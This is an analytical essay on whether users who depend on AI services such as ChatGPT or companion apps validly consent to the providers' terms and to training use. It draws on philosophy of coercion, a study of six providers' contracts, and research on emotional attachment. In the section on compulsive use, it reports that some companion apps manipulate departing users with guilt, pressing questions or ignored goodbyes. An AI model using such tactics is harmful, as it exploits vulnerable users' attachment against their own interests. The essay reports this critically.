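# When dependence makes consent to AI data use and terms of service invalid

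## What consent does, and what AI providers ask users to accept

To consent is to give someone a permission they did not have before. People do this in medicine, in sex, in lending and borrowing, and online, where they accept a company's terms by clicking a button or just by starting to use the site. Users of generative AI services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also accept a contract with the provider (the company that runs the service and writes its terms). The contract usually allows training use, which means using a person's conversations or content to train or improve AI models. Many people now rely on such a service for their job, their degree or someone to talk to. If refusing the terms would seriously harm them, it is fair to ask whether their acceptance gives the provider a valid permission. Philosophers, judges and data protection regulators have answered versions of that question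 using different tests.

### What consent changes

Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, describes a traveller who is desperate to catch a flight and asks to borrow a car. Until the owner agrees, the traveller has a duty to the owner not to take it. The owner's consent cancels that duty, so taking the car no longer wrongs the owner, even though the car, the drive and the traveller's motives are the same. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, calls such powers "remarkably magical", and Woodard, in *Bad Sex and Consent*, quotes Hurd's line that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party".

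Consent can cancel only the duties owed to the person who gives it. If the traveller had promised a third person never to drive that car, the owner's permission would not release them from that promise. Similarly, a user who tells a chatbot about a colleague's illness can waive their own claims over the text but not the colleague's. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve make the related point in *What Makes Personal Data Processing by Social Networking Services Permissible?* that when some people share their data, firms can work out private facts about others who shared almost nothing.

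### Four questions that "did they consent?" can mean

The word "consent" covers at least four questions, and the answers can come apart.

- Did the person agree? In an example from *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Daria believes she is proposing a kiss, Ezra believes she is asking whether he is warm enough, and he says yes. Ezra has not agreed to a kiss at all, validly or otherwise. Online, the doubt is usually about how little a person has to do. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), a user agrees by accepting them or, "in the absence of such agreement, by using the Services".
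- Was the agreement valid? An owner who hands over the keys at gunpoint has in some sense agreed, and the robber gains no permission. In a conversation with the legal philosopher Kimberly Ferzan that the University of Oxford (2026) published, the interviewer remarks that "did X consent?", often the central question in a rape case, looks like a question of fact but is really a moral one, about which conditions valid consent requires.
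- Was the act permissible, all things considered? Renzo adds that borrowing the car may still be wrong if the trip is unimportant and the owner's family will struggle for days without it. A provider could likewise hold valid consent from every user and still act wrongly, for instance towards the people those users wrote about.
- Will a court enforce the agreement? Courts go mostly by outward signs, so a click can bind someone who never read a word, provided that a contract formed in the first place. The reverse also happens. Someone who promises to lend a car as a favour has consented, and a court will normally not make them hand it over, because an enforceable contract generally requires each side to give something.

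So a user's acceptance may be perfectly real and still give the provider no moral permission, and a court may enforce it regardless.

### What makes agreement valid

The standard conditions for valid consent come from the medical ethics of Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, and Wolmarans and Voorhoeve apply them to data. The person must have enough information, understand the possible consequences, be competent to decide, and consent intentionally and freely. On this account, consenting freely means consenting without coercion or manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists only capacity, information and voluntariness, but the omission of intention makes little difference here.

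Dependence is the state of a user who has much at stake in a service and no good substitute for it. It bears mainly on freedom. Take a freelance translator whose glossaries and client history all sit inside one AI assistant. This person may know exactly what the new terms contain, be fully competent, and click "accept" on purpose. The doubt is about whether the click was free, and the privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog list coerced consent among the typical defects of digital agreements. (Competence can come into it too. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve cite evidence that a substantial share of people use social media compulsively, and the same worry may apply to AI companions.)

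Needing something badly, though, does not obviously make a choice unfree. Surgeons rightly accept the consent of a patient who will die without an operation. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve point out that, on the standard account, the range and quality of a person's options don't matter so long as nobody coerces or manipulates them. So if dependence undermines consent, it must do so through something more specific than need, such as how the user came to depend on the service, how the provider uses that dependence, or how poor the alternatives are. Much of the disagreement is over which of these factors undermine consent.

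### Consent without reading

Online consent plainly fails the information condition. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve cite studies in which most users wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy could not share their data without their permission. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in 2013 that people do not read privacy policies, do not understand them if they read them, lack the background to choose well if they understand them, and are prone to biased decisions even if they have that background.

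In *Online consent*, Chomanski and Lauwaert (2023) argue that consent of this sort is still valid, at least presumptively. They rely on the right not to know, which medical ethicists developed for patients who would rather not hear certain facts. In their central case, a committed Jehovah's Witness asks the doctors to do everything possible and says he does not want to know whether that includes transfusions. If the doctors go ahead, he cannot complain that they lacked his consent. His consent would look suspect if he had simply been unaware that transfusions were likely, and the only difference is that he chose his ignorance. They think a web user who sees a link to the policy and clicks "accept" without opening it has made the same choice.

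Choosing not to read the policies isn't foolish either, because reading them takes time. Chomanski and Lauwaert cite an old estimate that reading every policy people agree to would cost more than $780 billion in lost productive time. Critics of the right not to know object that people who lack crucial information cannot govern their own lives, so autonomy cannot justify their ignorance. Chomanski and Lauwaert reply, citing surveys, that users skip the details but already have the gist. In one survey, 89% of respondents knew that Google collects personal information about them, and 81% knew that it does so to target advertisements.

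That answer is weaker for AI. The surveys concern search and advertising, which most people had experienced for years. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) argues that someone can know that a company will train on their data and still be unable to foresee what the resulting model will produce from it. Withdrawing consent later does little good, because the data has already shaped the model's parameters and removing its influence is very hard. A right not to know fits less well when nobody has the facts than when a person could look them up.

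Chomanski and Lauwaert's argument also depends partly on their example. Their typical user is visiting the European Parliament's website, which has one button for accepting analytics cookies and another for refusing them. Users can refuse most clauses in an AI provider's contract only by leaving the service. A dependent user may skip the text because nothing in it could change what they click, and that is a poor example of exercising a right. Chomanski and Lauwaert do not claim otherwise. They say that answering the charge of ignorance does not answer the complaints about freedom and competence, and that whether internet companies behave well in writing such long policies is a separate question.

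Some philosophers take the middle position that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, even if the person does not use it. In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, Miller and Wertheimer defend a view of this kind for medical research, partly because researchers' responsibility for what participants understand has reasonable limits. If the same view is applied to online terms, it matters how easily a willing reader could find and follow them.

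### What six AI services ask for

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, March 2026) examines the terms of six AI services from the position of a consumer in the European Union who is willing to read them. Two services come from established technology giants (Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot), two from outside the United States (Le Chat from Mistral in France, and DeepSeek from China) and two from prominent newer companies (OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude). The study covers 21 documents, using copies archived on 6 November 2025, and includes a linked document only if the provider had made it part of the contract. It therefore excludes OpenAI's privacy policy.

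Their codebook has 59 questions about the service, the user's inputs, the model's outputs and the legal conditions, most with a fixed set of possible answers. Four annotators worked in pairs, so two people coded each service. In 57 cases only one of the two recorded a piece of information, and in 29 they recorded different things. An annotator with experience of legal terms then reviewed the text with each pair until they agreed. The table gives the main results as Pandit and colleagues report them.

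| Subject | What the user accepts | Differences between services |
|---|---|---|
| Training use | The provider trains on inputs and outputs unless the user opts out | Google covers this in its privacy policy, outside the terms |
| Human review | Automated filtering of content, with no detail on methods | Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI mention human review |
| Liability | The user alone answers for inputs and for outputs | None |
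| Quality | No assurance of accuracy, performance or stability | None |
| Changes | New terms on 30 days' notice; changes to the service without notice | None |
| Disputes | The consumer's local law applies | DeepSeek: Chinese law and proceedings in China. Mistral: proceedings in France |
| Rights in outputs | The user receives them but may not train models on them | DeepSeek allows such training |
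| Breach of the terms | The provider may suspend or end the service | Anthropic may also degrade it |

Some of the more detailed entries deserve caution. For example, the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether humans take part in moderation. None of the 59 questions covers how long a provider keeps conversations, although a user needs to know this to judge the risk of a leak or the value of deleting a chat. The study also contains little about arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court and are much more common in the contracts that providers offer to Americans.

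The row on training use leaves out two facts that matter for consent. First, the terms are the same for people who pay and people who do not. Pandit and colleagues accept that one can defend training on users' data in exchange for a free service, but they argue that this defence fails when a paying customer still has to find the opt-out. Second, if a user who has opted out gives Anthropic feedback on a reply, for example with the thumbs-up button, the company may still train on that conversation.

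An opt-out lets users refuse training use and keep the service, so even a very dependent user need not give in on this point. Dependence matters more for the clauses that nobody can decline, such as the allocation of liability and the change clause, which lets the provider alter the contract on its own. An archived version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* binds the user to the terms "including any changes made to them in accordance with the Terms", so someone who accepts today also accepts wording that does not exist yet. For training use, the question is whether the user agreed at all, since someone who never found the setting has not made a choice about it. Pandit and colleagues add that in Europe the switch to opt-outs replaces consent with the provider's "legitimate interest" as the legal ground for using personal data.

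Users need a fair opportunity to understand the terms, but five of the six providers spread theirs over several documents. The link to Copilot's terms led to a marketing page on every device and browser the researchers tried. Trained annotators struggled to find the contract and often disagreed about what it said, so an ordinary user has little chance of finding and understanding it.

Pandit and colleagues conclude that many of these clauses are potentially unfair under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, under which a term is unfair if it runs against good faith and creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. They judge DeepSeek's requirement that Chinese law apply to be unfair, not just potentially so. These are the researchers' readings of the directive, not a court's. The providers of Claude, Le Chat and ChatGPT all revised some of their documents after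 the analysis ended in November 2025, though a preliminary look suggested that several of the same problems remained. *Chat Ts&Cs* (Michels, Millard and abou Farhat, 2026) surveys a wider sample of 20 standard contracts from 13 providers, including commercial contracts.

### Two ways to judge the user's freedom

On a baseline-relative account, consent is invalid for lack of freedom when the provider obtained it by a threat, meaning a proposal to leave the user below some baseline if they refuse. An offer, which would raise the user above the baseline if they accept, does not invalidate consent. Whether consent is valid can therefore depend on which baseline is the right one.

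On a welfare-based account, a transaction is legitimate when the options it gives the user are good enough for the user's life and aims. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve defend a version in which the value of the user's choices, rather than consent, justifies what the company does.

Both accounts require facts about the user, so we first ask how dependent the user is and what they would lose by leaving. We then ask whether the provider's proposal is a threat or an offer, and then how well the available options serve the user. A deal might pass both tests and still take unfair advantage of someone, so we also ask whether exploitation makes consent invalid. Finally, we ask how American courts treat online terms, what happens when a provider changes the terms for people who already depend on the service, and what European data protection law means by "freely given" consent. We need to answer all of these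 questions to judge whether a particular user's consent is valid and what the provider should do if it isn't.

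## Measuring how dependent a user is

The usual account of dependence comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), he proposed that one party depends more on another the more they care about the goals the other helps them reach, and less the more easily they could reach those goals elsewhere. The drawbacks of going elsewhere also count, so an employee with other job offers depends only slightly less on their current employer if every offer means hours of travel.

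Emerson then defined power in terms of dependence. A provider's power over a user is how much of the user's resistance it could overcome, and this equals the user's dependence on the provider. The provider has this power even if it never asks for anything unwelcome. Power in this sense belongs to a relationship, so a huge company can have very little of it over a particular customer. Dependence in one area can also create power in another. In one of Emerson's examples, someone who depends on another person for love and respect may let that person draw them into crime. Similarly, a user who needs an assistant for programming may accept an unrelated clause about their data that they would otherwise resist.

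People in a weak position also tend to change their values so that the stronger party's demands hurt less, which Emerson called cost reduction. Someone who disliked the use of their data for training when they signed up may decide, after a year of relying on the service, that they have nothing to hide. So dependent users' survey answers that they don't mind a term are fairly weak evidence of what they would have accepted from a stronger position.

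### The exit cost

The exit cost turns this definition into a number. It is what a user loses in the first year by leaving:

yearly exit cost = 12 × (monthly value of the service − monthly value of the next best option) + switching cost

"Value" here means the most the user would pay each month, minus the subscription. The switching cost is whatever the user loses only once, such as the hours it takes to set up a new tool. Emerson did not say how the stakes and the alternatives combine, which he considered an empirical question. Subtraction is the simplest choice, and it allows a user to value a service highly while hardly depending on it.

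Four invented users will serve as test cases from here on.

| User | Service, per month | Next best option, per month | Switching cost | Exit cost, first year | Exit cost, each later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $60 | $55 | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| Ben | $400 | $340 | $900 | $1,620 | $720 |
| Chloe | $150 | $0 | $200 | $2,000 | $1,800 |
| Dev | – | – | – | Fails the course | – |

Ana uses a chatbot casually, for recipes and the odd email. Ben is a freelance programmer, and his $900 is mostly the value of the working time he would lose while learning a rival tool and rewriting his instructions for it. Chloe talks to a companion app most evenings and knows of nothing that could replace it. Her $200 is a rough dollar value for the distress of leaving. Dev is a student whose university requires him to use a particular assistant, and he fails the course if he refuses the assistant's terms.

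Chloe would lose more by leaving her service than Ben would by leaving his. He gets far more from his service, but he could keep 85% of that value by switching, while she could keep none of hers.

The exit cost also measures the provider's power. If Ben thinks one year ahead, he will accept any new term that costs him less than $1,620, because leaving costs more. If he thinks three years ahead, leaving costs him $3,060 ($900 once and $720 a year), so he will accept terms that cost him up to $1,020 a year. Ana will leave over any term that costs her more than $60.

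Real users may have little idea what they would pay. Experiments that pay people to give up a service, discussed later, are one way to find out. Dollar figures also don't show how much the money matters to the user. A $1,620 loss may be a nuisance to one freelancer but equal several weeks' rent for another.

### Practical reliance and stored history

Two users can find a service equally hard to leave for different reasons. They may rely on it for practical tasks, have years of history stored in it, feel attached to it, or use it compulsively, or their employer or school may require it. The reason matters because, on some views, a provider coerces users when it exploits a need it caused.

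The best-documented case of users losing something they relied on is OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. OpenAI restored it within days, after protests under the hashtag #keep4o, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 13% described practical dependence and 27% described attachment, including 6% that described both. One user had treated the model as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business".

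Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and used a language model to classify them. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% said nothing else was equivalent, and 11% cited personalised support or a shared history. These posts come from people who cared enough to protest, and Lai's came from only 381 accounts. When OpenAI announced the retirement, it said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The posts are therefore good evidence of what some users lose, but not of how many lose it.

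A user's practical reliance on a tool shows when their work slows or stops without it. The provider causes this kind of dependence mainly by making something useful, and much of the rest comes from the user learning the model's quirks and building routines around it. But a provider that withdraws a model at short notice causes the disruption that follows.

The provider controls stored history more directly, because it decides what users can take with them. Wu cites an argument by Barbara Engels (2016) that users who cannot move their data lose bargaining power when prices or services change. One test of this dependence is what a user would lose if the account closed tomorrow, which is often less than users fear. ChatGPT lets users export past conversations, and European data protection law gives people a limited right to a machine-readable copy of personal data they have supplied.

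An export contains only text, though, and some users want the model itself. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one protester wrote of a companion. But when the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users tried to recreate their companion on another service, according to research by Jaime Banks that Lai describes. How far a relationship can move to another service therefore depends partly on what the user thinks the companion is. Technical skill also helps. At the time of Wu's study, OpenAI still offered developers a fixed version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Someone like Ben could have connected it to his own tools, but Chloe probably could not have done so without help.

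### Emotional attachment

The best-known attempt to measure attachment to chatbots is the OpenAI and MIT Media Lab study *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured emotional dependence with a questionnaire about distress at separation and the feeling of needing the chatbot. After the first week, the average score was 1.45, near the bottom of the 1 to 5 scale.

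Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the study lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and scored higher for problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that does harm. But they chose how long to use it, so people already prone to attachment may simply have talked for longer. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Few participants can have resembled Chloe, because they averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and, according to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), received $100 for finishing.

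Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different chatbot interfaces. Surprisingly, at equal usage, people who talked to the expressive voice ended up less dependent than people who typed. The researchers suggest that a text interface may leave users free to imagine whatever personality suits them.

A later trial varied the chatbot's manner more precisely. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activations of an open model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for a short conversation every weekday over four weeks. Participants with the warmer versions reported 6 points more sadness on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and more interest in future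 AI companionship. They also found the chatbot more engaging, but this difference shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they treat as an early sign of dependency. Moving people from a cold version of the chatbot to a warm one produced roughly one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 if they also talked about emotional subjects. Most of the 23% would probably have shown the pattern with a colder chatbot too.

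Giving the model access to earlier conversations had almost no effect on attachment. That is hard to reconcile with the #keep4o posts, in which 63% of those citing a shared history also cited trust or emotional support. Four weeks may be too short for a shared history to affect attachment.

Providers therefore cause some attachment through their design choices. OpenAI seems to accept this, since Wu notes that the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Users' circumstances also contribute. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reports interviews and conversations in which one user felt sad about confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". A provider can profit from that user's isolation even if it did not cause it.

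The results also complicate Chloe's figures, because the $150 a month measures how much she wants the app. If people can want a companion more while enjoying it less and gaining nothing in health, her exit cost may accurately measure the provider's power over her but not what she would lose by leaving.

### Compulsive use

An attached user may be content, whereas a compulsive user keeps going back against their own better judgement. The evidence of compulsion is failed attempts to cut down, or use that displaces sleep, work and friends. In *Free and Always Will Be?*, the philosopher Kathryn Norlock argues that unpredictable rewards make social media users return in this way, even when they are far from addicted. A user may be competent when they accept the terms and become less so while using the site. "We are not as free to leave social media as we are to enter," Norlock writes. If that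 also holds for chatbots, a user's first acceptance is better evidence of free choice than any later one.

Some companion apps discourage users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested six apps by having GPT play the user, exchange four messages and then say goodbye, and collected 200 replies from each app. Some replies implied that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot, pressed the user with questions, or ignored the goodbye. A review of the field, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports that five of the six apps used these manipulative tactics, and that the tactics increased engagement among ordinary adults.

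A provider whose product does this has contributed to the problem, whether or not anyone designed the replies that way. But the experiments concern only the end of a conversation. Getting someone to send a few more messages is very different from stopping them from closing their account, so the results don't prove that users cannot leave.

There is also evidence that AI companions are less habit-forming than their reputation suggests. The same review describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Many users also quit. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and 439 of them responded to a follow-up about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. It is unknown how many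 of the 63% who did not reply had also stopped.

### Use that an employer or school requires

Dev has no particular feelings about the assistant, but he wants to pass, and the university decides whether he does. Its rule requiring the assistant means he cannot refuse the provider's terms. The university could remove almost all the difficulty of leaving by letting students use another tool. This kind of dependence is easy to document from the written rule, the penalty for breaking it and whether anyone grants exceptions. The provider did not cause the requirement, unless it pressed the university to adopt it.

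Users also have fewer choices on institutional accounts. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, all business and university workspaces move to the newest models automatically, and older ones remain available only for a limited transition period. One #keep4o protester complained of being "stuck on a teams account" without GPT-4o.

An institution, however, can bargain for terms that an individual student cannot. In *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, an essay for the research organisation Data Society, Kane (2026) notes that universities are negotiating with AI companies to keep their users' data out of model training. Dev may have no choice about using the assistant but still get better terms on training use than Ana, who never looked for the opt-out.

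### How much competition helps

Alternatives are easy to find for ordinary tasks. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 170 active users reported using 2.83 AI services on average, and only 17.6% used just one. The paper takes this as a sign of low switching costs, though its sample was unusually comfortable with technology. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) found that four in five users have tried a second assistant, but only about 43% deliberately use different ones for different tasks. Having tried a second assistant does little to protect users from dependence if all their work is in one place.

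Businesses diversify their AI use further. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites surveys of 100 large companies in which the share using three or more model families rose from 68% to 81% between May 2025 and January 2026. It also describes Harvey, a legal AI company that built its product entirely on OpenAI's models. In 2025 Harvey found that seven models, three of them from other labs, beat its original system on its own legal benchmark, and it now divides work among three labs. A firm like Harvey has reduced its dependence as Emerson would recommend, by cultivating alternatives. This does not make its employees less dependent if the firm still tells them which assistant to use.

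Competing services help Ana a lot and Ben a fair amount. Ben's next best option is worth $340 only because good competitors exist. Competitors help Chloe little, because she values one character in particular, and they don't help Dev at all.

Competition also helps only if the rival's terms are better. The clauses on liability and quality, for example, are the same in substance at all six services that Pandit and colleagues studied. If Ben objects to those clauses, switching to a rival would cost him $1,620 and leave him with the same clauses. To measure how dependent he is with respect to them, we have to compare his present service with the best option that lacks them, such as a model running on his own computer. If that were worth $150 a month to him, with the same switching cost, his exit cost would be $3,900. So the same person can be slightly dependent on a provider with respect to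 a clause that only it uses, and heavily dependent with respect to one that the whole industry uses.

### When dependence counts as coercion

Among lawyers, the idea that dependence undermines digital consent owes much to Richards and Hartzog's *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019). They distinguish three kinds of defective consent: unwitting, coerced and incapacitated. Their ideal is a knowing and voluntary agreement between parties with equal bargaining power and significant resources. They would keep consent, but they think it works best when people face the choice rarely, can easily picture the possible harm and have good reason to take the decision seriously. The further a case departs from these conditions, the more suspect they think consent becomes.

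Users of AI services accept new terms only occasionally, so the frequency of requests is not much of a problem. But the harm from having their data used for training is hard to picture, and dependence removes much of their reason to take the decision seriously, because there is little point in studying a contract they cannot realistically refuse.

Equal bargaining power is a demanding ideal. No one who buys a train ticket has it. Bietti (2020), in *Consent as a Free Pass*, argues that consent can change people's rights and duties only if objectionable imbalances of power have not shaped the setting in which they decide, and that platforms fail this condition. If we applied that to individual users, Ana's consent would be as doubtful as Ben's, since both face the same enormous company. Yet Ana can walk away for $60. Bietti can accept this, because her target is the general practice of relying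 on notice and consent, and she says that she is not assessing individual instances. For an individual, the exit cost is the better guide. (Market dominance also matters in European law, as a factor in whether consent is free.)

A high exit cost alone doesn't show coercion. The surgical patient from the previous section has an extremely high exit cost and still consents validly. But the exit cost can show whether dependence changed what the user accepted. Suppose a new clause would cost Ana and Ben each about $10 a year in risk and annoyance. Both would accept it, and Ben would do so even if he depended on the service as little as Ana does. If the clause instead cost each of them $500 a year, Ana would leave and Ben would stay, but only because leaving would cost him more.

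## Tests that compare the proposal with a baseline

People accept most proposals because refusing would leave them worse off, so that reason alone cannot make consent invalid. A robbery victim hands over money to stay alive, and a café customer hands over money to get lunch. Robert Nozick's article "Coercion" (1969), which began the modern debate, distinguishes the two cases by classing the robber's proposal as a threat, which is coercive, and the café's as an offer, which is not.

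### Nozick's two baselines

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of Nozick's analysis with six conditions. P coerces Q into not doing something if (1) P wants to prevent Q from doing it, (2) P makes a claim to Q, (3) the claim is that P will respond in a way that makes doing it less attractive to Q than not doing it, (4) Q finds the claim credible, (5) Q does not do it, and (6) part of Q's reason is to make P's response less likely.

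Suppose a provider writes to its users, "Accept the new terms by 1 March or lose your account." The provider wants to prevent refusals and names a consequence that makes refusing unattractive. Users believe the warning, and many accept partly to avoid losing their accounts. The message meets all six conditions, but so does setting a price for anything. Scott Anderson illustrates the problem in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* with a first edition of Mill's *On Liberty*. If he owns it and someone badly wants it, he can ask an enormous price and "threaten" to keep the book otherwise, which few people would call coercion.

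To tell the bookseller from the robber, we have to compare each proposal with another situation, which Nozick called the baseline. Each proposal has two possible outcomes, depending on the recipient's answer, and we compare the one the recipient likes less with the baseline. The robbery victim's worse outcome is to keep the money and get hurt. People who keep their money don't normally get hurt, so this outcome is below the baseline and the robber has made a threat. The book lover's worse outcome is to go without the book, which is where he started, so Anderson has made an offer. The wording of a proposal doesn't determine which kind it is, since a company selling a life-saving drug could say "your money or your life" just as a robber could.

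Nozick took the baseline to be the normal or expected course of events. As Kiener explains in *Coercion*, this can mean the statistical baseline, which is what one would predict, or the moral baseline, which is what morality requires. The two usually coincide, but they differ in Nozick's best-known example, in which an owner beats a slave every morning for reasons unrelated to the slave's behaviour. One day the owner promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs a certain act. This is an offer relative to the statistical baseline, because the slave would otherwise be beaten as usual, but a threat relative to the moral baseline, because nobody should beat or own him.

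The two baselines can also conflict in the opposite direction. Nozick imagined a drug dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 and now refuses unless the addict also does something unpleasant. By the statistical baseline this is a threat, since it is worse for the addict than the usual sale. Morality presumably requires the dealer to sell no drugs at all, so by the moral baseline it is an offer. Nozick thought that the slave and the addict both face threats. He held that when the baselines differ, the right one is "the course of events that the recipient of the action prefers", which is the moral baseline for the slave and the statistical one for the addict.

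This rule counts many ordinary business decisions as threats. Customers prefer last year's price to a higher one, but a shop doesn't coerce them by raising its prices. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, discusses this example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt and adds that the new price is merely unattractive if the buyer can get a better one elsewhere. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to decide whether a proposal is a threat even when the baselines agree, which makes the problem worse. Workers would like pay without work and households would like free electricity, so an employer who fires a shirker would also count as coercive.

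### Wertheimer's three tests

In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer distinguished three tests. The statistical test compares the proposal with what would normally happen. The moral test compares it with what the recipient has a right to. The phenomenological test depends on how the proposal looks and feels to the recipient.

In his drowning case, A comes across B drowning and proposes to rescue him for $10,000. The proposal is an offer by the statistical test, because B would otherwise drown. But if A has a duty to rescue B, it is a threat by the moral test, because A is making B pay for something A already owes him. It could be either by the phenomenological test, since B may feel grateful, robbed, or both.

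How a proposal feels to a dependent user is a particularly poor guide to whether it is a threat. People get used to what they have and may experience any change as a threat, whether or not they had a right to the old arrangement. The cost reduction that Emerson described has the opposite effect, because the users who depend most on a service have the most reason to persuade themselves that they don't mind the change.

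Wertheimer used the moral test and added a second condition. A proposal invalidates consent only if it threatens to leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating a right, and leaves them no reasonable choice but to give in. The second condition excludes trivial threats. Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, imagines a robber who says "Your money or I mock you!" We would expect the victim to put up with the mockery, and if he pays, he can hardly claim that the robber forced him.

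The best argument for the moral test comes from a pair of cases that Garnett (2018) discusses in *Coercion*. In one, a private pharmacist sells urgently needed medicine for $50, a reasonable price that the customer can easily afford. In the other, a public pharmacist, whose job is to dispense the same medicine for free, demands a $50 kickback. The need, the price and the refusal to hand over the medicine without payment are the same in both cases. But only the second customer could justifiably demand the money back, and the obvious explanation is that only the second had a right to the medicine for free.

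If the moral test is correct, some threats leave consent intact because the person making them is free to carry them out. *On the moral objection to coercion* (2015) gives the examples of a coach who threatens to make late players run laps and a prosecutor who secures a guilty plea by threatening further charges that she has good reason to believe are true. A provider that may stop serving a customer whenever it likes would be in the same position as the coach.

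Blackmail is a difficulty for this view, since a blackmailer often threatens to do something legitimate. Kiener's *Consent, Threats, and Offers* (2019) describes a clinical researcher, Roger, who threatens to report Peter's drug crimes to the police unless Peter joins a clinical trial. Roger has a right to report the crimes, yet Peter's consent is surely invalid. In a variation, the police are already investigating Peter, and Roger offers to destroy a piece of evidence if Peter enrols. This is a genuine offer, since Peter has no claim to Roger's help and Roger will do nothing if Peter refuses. Kiener thinks Peter's consent is still invalid, because Roger is misusing his power and has no reasonable grounds for the demand.

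The variation is less convincing than the original because Roger is proposing to commit a crime himself, which may be why the bargain looks wrong. But the blackmail case does show that a legitimate act can become illegitimate pressure when it has no proper connection with what the person demands. A clause about training use has a fairly good connection with the service, since training on conversations is one way of improving the assistant that the user wants. A provider that threatened to close Ben's account unless he handed over his clients' phone numbers would be much closer to Roger.

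### Can an offer coerce?

Zimmerman objects that the moral test has the order of explanation backwards. We condemn coercion because it takes away people's freedom. If we first had to establish that the slave owner is violating the slave's rights, we would already have grounds for complaint, and calling the proposal coercive would add nothing. So he looked for an account that does not rely on rights, and concluded that some genuine offers are coercive.

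Zimmerman always uses what would normally happen as the baseline, which makes the slave owner's proposal an offer. The offer is coercive because the slave would strongly prefer a different starting point that is feasible, and the owner actively prevents him from having it. In Zimmerman's main illustration, A kidnaps Q and abandons him on an island where A has a factory with much worse jobs than those on the mainland. The next day A offers Q one of these jobs so that he won't starve. B, who owns the island's only other factory and has equally bad jobs, gets to the beach first and makes the same offer. Zimmerman thinks that both exploit Q but only A coerces him, because A is the one keeping him from the mainland.

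The same reasoning applies to two sellers who charge an outrageous price for penicillin. One has quietly bought up the whole supply, and the other has the only stock left after an accident destroyed the rest. Zimmerman is inclined to say that only the first coerces the buyer.

One reply is that A coerced Q by kidnapping him, and the job offer only takes advantage of the kidnapping. This may be a dispute about words, since A cannot hold Q to the contract either way. More importantly, Zimmerman's theory is about who coerces whom, and he thinks consent can be invalid without coercion. If a passer-by who had nothing to do with the accident rescues a drowning man who promises his life savings in return, Zimmerman thinks the promise is probably void even though nobody coerced the man.

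In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg describes a millionaire who offers to pay for the treatment that will save a poor woman's child if she sleeps with him. The millionaire caused neither the illness nor the poverty, so on Zimmerman's account he does not coerce her. Feinberg thinks he does, because she "has no choice" but to comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence. On this view, coercion depends on the pressure that the person feels. But then an extremely tempting offer can coerce, and so can a threat to pat someone on the back if that terrifies them. Kiener adds that philosophers who define coercion without moral terms often admit that they cannot directly explain when coercion invalidates consent.

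Daniel Lyons tried to combine the baselines. His 1975 formula, which Zimmerman quotes, covers offers in which the recipient is rationally reluctant to give what is asked in return. Such an offer is coercive if the recipient knows either that he has a right to the thing on easier terms, or that the proposer would have given it to him on easier terms if the chance of this trade had not come up. The second condition would count many changes to online terms as coercive, because a provider would probably have left the old terms alone if its users' conversations had been useless for training. It would also count a shop as coercive for raising the price of something that has become popular. Lyons later compared five competing formulas, including his own. He rejected the other four, conceded that two odd cases threatened his, and sketched an alternative to defining coercion.

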